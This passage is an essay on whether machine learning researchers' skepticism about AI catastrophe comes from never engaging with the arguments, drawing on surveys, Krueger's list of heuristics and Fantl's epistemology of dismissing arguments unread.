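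Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents' opinions hardly moved, and Field couldn't show that any of the readings had an effect. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, one might have expected a larger change. But the excerpts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so he could have detected only a large effect.

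Gates's conversations seem to have had more effect. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and people may overstate an interview's effect when the interviewer asks about it. Still, if the answers are roughly right, many of these researchers hadn't based their earlier opinions on a close look at the arguments.

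Surveys about what worries researchers most are a poor substitute for asking whether they have engaged with the arguments. In the survey that Responsible AI UK described, 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. One respondent, whom the survey team used as an example of concern about malicious use, wrote that he was not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue, but about people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit. He had evidently considered the rogue AI, at least long enough to set it aside, and the 3% figure doesn't separate him from someone who had never heard of it.

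These studies make it likely that many machine learning researchers had little exposure to the literature on AI catastrophe in 2022 and at the time of Field's survey. Familiarity has probably risen since, as resignations and open letters have made headlines. But the reply to the charge of evasion depends on there being a group that has considered neither the danger nor any reason to doubt it, and none of the studies identifies such a group.

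### Why someone might never look

Even where engagement really is missing, herding is only one possible cause. Krueger, whose 2023 article blamed culture and history, had given a more sympathetic explanation four years earlier. Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, starts from the fact that nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, so people use rules of thumb to decide which ones deserve attention. He lists eight that someone who has barely encountered the case for AI risk might apply:

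- The people raising the concern are outsiders, not experts.
- Alarm about new technology has a poor track record.
- Nobody can explain concretely how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- Nobody can test it.
- It is too extreme, and reality tends to be more mundane.
- It doesn't fit the researcher's own experience, in which AI systems are "dumb as doorknobs".
- It is too far off for anyone to anticipate specific problems.

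Krueger thinks many of these reactions involve misunderstandings, and that a researcher shouldn't refuse to listen when someone they respect presents the case well. But he is unsure whether researchers who have seen only a few headlines about Elon Musk have any duty to look into it. A researcher who applied these rules alone would reach the same result as one whose colleagues scoffed at the idea.

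Others may have looked and given up. Proponents of the 2022 diagnosis said that there was already a huge amount of introductory material, more than enough to make the case. A reader who had worked through most of the items they linked to replied that the amount was part of the difficulty, because newcomers couldn't tell what was worth their time. Many pieces were old, and it was unclear whether they still applied. Others were very long, listed ideas without connecting them, or were too informal to evaluate. The reader was left thinking "there were a lot of assumptions and handwaves in all that" and unsure whether any of them mattered. This reader was trying to decide whether to put more effort into the subject, and fear of colleagues did not cause the difficulty.

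Some researchers think alignment is someone else's problem. Gates asked 55 of the interviewees whether they might work on it, and 13 showed some interest. The others mostly said that they had different priorities and skills, or that they would first need to see examples of the problem in existing systems. A commenter on Krueger's list offered a less flattering explanation that also doesn't depend on colleagues' influence: if AI could kill everyone, then the researchers building it are the bad guys, and the easiest way for them to avoid that conclusion is to dismiss the argument.

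### Dismissing an argument unread

A safety researcher complained that Krueger had written some of his heuristics as straw men, since he plainly didn't believe, for example, that only outsiders were worried. The researcher thought the heuristic about testing mixed a serious point with a bad one. The serious point is that people do better work when they quickly find out whether they were right, which isn't possible in research on a disaster that can happen only once. That lack of feedback had kept the researcher out of the field for years. The bad point is that one should believe only what someone has tested. If somebody tells you that lamb's blood on your door tonight will save your child, you have to decide before you can see whether it works.

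The editor of a newsletter on alignment research went through the same list and found six of the eight heuristics compelling even after studying the arguments. They made him "distinctly more skeptical" of AI risk. The two he left out, about outsiders and science fiction, stop being persuasive once you learn that experts share the concern, while the other six remain persuasive. So when a researcher says that nobody can test the idea, or that technological doomsayers are usually wrong, you can't tell whether he has read the arguments.

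*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* tries to turn the instinct into a proper inference. It argues that human life has improved along a fairly steady trend that survived many disasters, and that this trend is evidence against extinction, which would break it. Someone may have a very good technical theory of why AI is dangerous, but even very good theories have had a mixed record throughout history. A commenter on the post accepted such heuristics as a first-pass judgment of a field, but objected to people treating them as a substitute for engaging with the arguments. The commenter said that people who have engaged should either be able to say what they disagree with or take the conclusion more seriously.

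The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could look back on a trend that ended in human extinction. It does show that ordinary disasters seldom stop progress for long.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends something stronger than a first-pass judgment. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), he argues that people can sometimes know that an argument goes wrong without finding the error, and needn't always engage with it. His *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024) sets out the reasoning in three steps:

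1. You can know that a controversial claim is true even when you can't find a flaw in an argument against it.
2. If you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it persuade you.

Zeno's arguments that nothing moves are an extreme case. Each step can seem compelling, and you may never find the mistake, but you know there is one because you know that things move. Fantl applies this to live controversies too, such as vaccines and who shot John F. Kennedy. He concludes that it isn't enough to complain that someone hasn't engaged with your argument; you also have to show that they don't know what they claim to know.

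A machine learning skeptic can use this defense only if he knows that AI won't cause a catastrophe. Fantl compares his principle to the rule that a gun is safe to fire if it's empty, which is true but dangerous for someone who wrongly believes that the gun is empty. He says little about how to tell whether you know something. A skeptic and a concerned researcher can each claim to know, and then each may ignore the other. The charge of evasion wouldn't succeed by itself either, because a concerned researcher who knew that AI was dangerous could dismiss the skeptics' essays without reading them. Someone would have to examine the arguments about AI to find out which of them is entitled to ignore the other.

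Fantl thinks being an amateur can even help. An amateur who finds an argument convincing can reason that it would seem convincing to him even if it were flawed, since he doesn't really understand it, and that an expert could probably find the flaw. Ballantyne objects that an amateur's sense of what is obvious is unreliable because it hasn't been trained on enough of the relevant evidence. Fantl answers that people have other support for their beliefs, and know plenty outside their expertise, such as that the Earth goes around the sun. But people know this because astronomers investigated it. If a skeptic trusts that some colleague could find the flaw in the case for AI risk, it matters whether any colleague has tried.

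### Doing without the herding story

If a specific group of researchers rejected an argument for AI danger without examining it, they would have rejected it whether or not it was sound. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing about the argument's soundness from their verdict. This is true whether the researchers copied one another, were too busy, lost patience with the literature or relied on a sensible rule of thumb.

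A concerned researcher who wants to persuade an outsider not to defer to such a group can therefore leave out conference culture and fear of ridicule. He only has to show that its members haven't read or considered the argument, a claim they can correct by pointing to a response. Claims about their hidden motives are much harder for them to answer. If he adds that they were herding, he may help explain how so many clever people overlooked the argument, and learn how to get their attention. But he has hardly strengthened the case against deferring to them, because he had already shown that their verdict on the argument was worth little.

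One objection is that a heuristic can be reliable even if the person using it never engages with the arguments. Suppose that out of 1,000 predictions that a new technology will cause a catastrophe, 10 come true. A researcher who rejects all of them unread will be right 99% of the time.

He will also be wrong about all ten of the true ones. His accuracy comes entirely from the rarity of such catastrophes, and he would give the same answer about any prediction. An outsider who knows the record starts at 1% and should stay there after hearing that he rejects the prediction about AI. If she didn't know the record, learning it should lower her estimate a great deal, but she could have learned it from a historian. The objection is right that she may have good grounds for doubting the danger, but those grounds are the record, and she shouldn't count the researcher's verdict as further evidence.

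Some heuristics do separate true alarms from false ones. Suppose 80% of false alarms and 40% of true ones lack a concrete account of how the disaster would happen. Finding that an alarm lacks such an account then halves the odds that it's true, so someone who starts at 1% should end up near 0.5%. But an outsider can often apply this test herself, so a researcher who applies it for her adds information only if he is better at recognizing a concrete account.

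The heuristic about personal experience is different, because an outsider can't apply it. Someone who has trained hundreds of AI systems knows things about how they behave and fail that an outsider can't learn from an essay. If he reports that his systems show no sign of pursuing goals of their own, that is evidence about AI and should count, even if he has never read about instrumental convergence or any other argument for danger. How much it should count depends on how similar future systems will be to his. The researcher in Krueger's list was describing the systems of 2019, and his experience is a poor guide to the ones companies are training in 2026.

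The herding story is also useful when skeptics did examine the arguments. An outsider can't discount their verdict for lack of engagement, but she has reason to discount it if she has evidence that they hide their conclusions, or that they stopped looking for flaws in the reassuring arguments once their colleagues had accepted them.

Concerned researchers lose some authority by the same reasoning. Field found that his most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than the others. Many people who fear AI have presumably never worked through the technical arguments that developers could detect a deceptive system. Their opinion of those arguments is weak evidence, and a skeptic can say so without calling them a cult.
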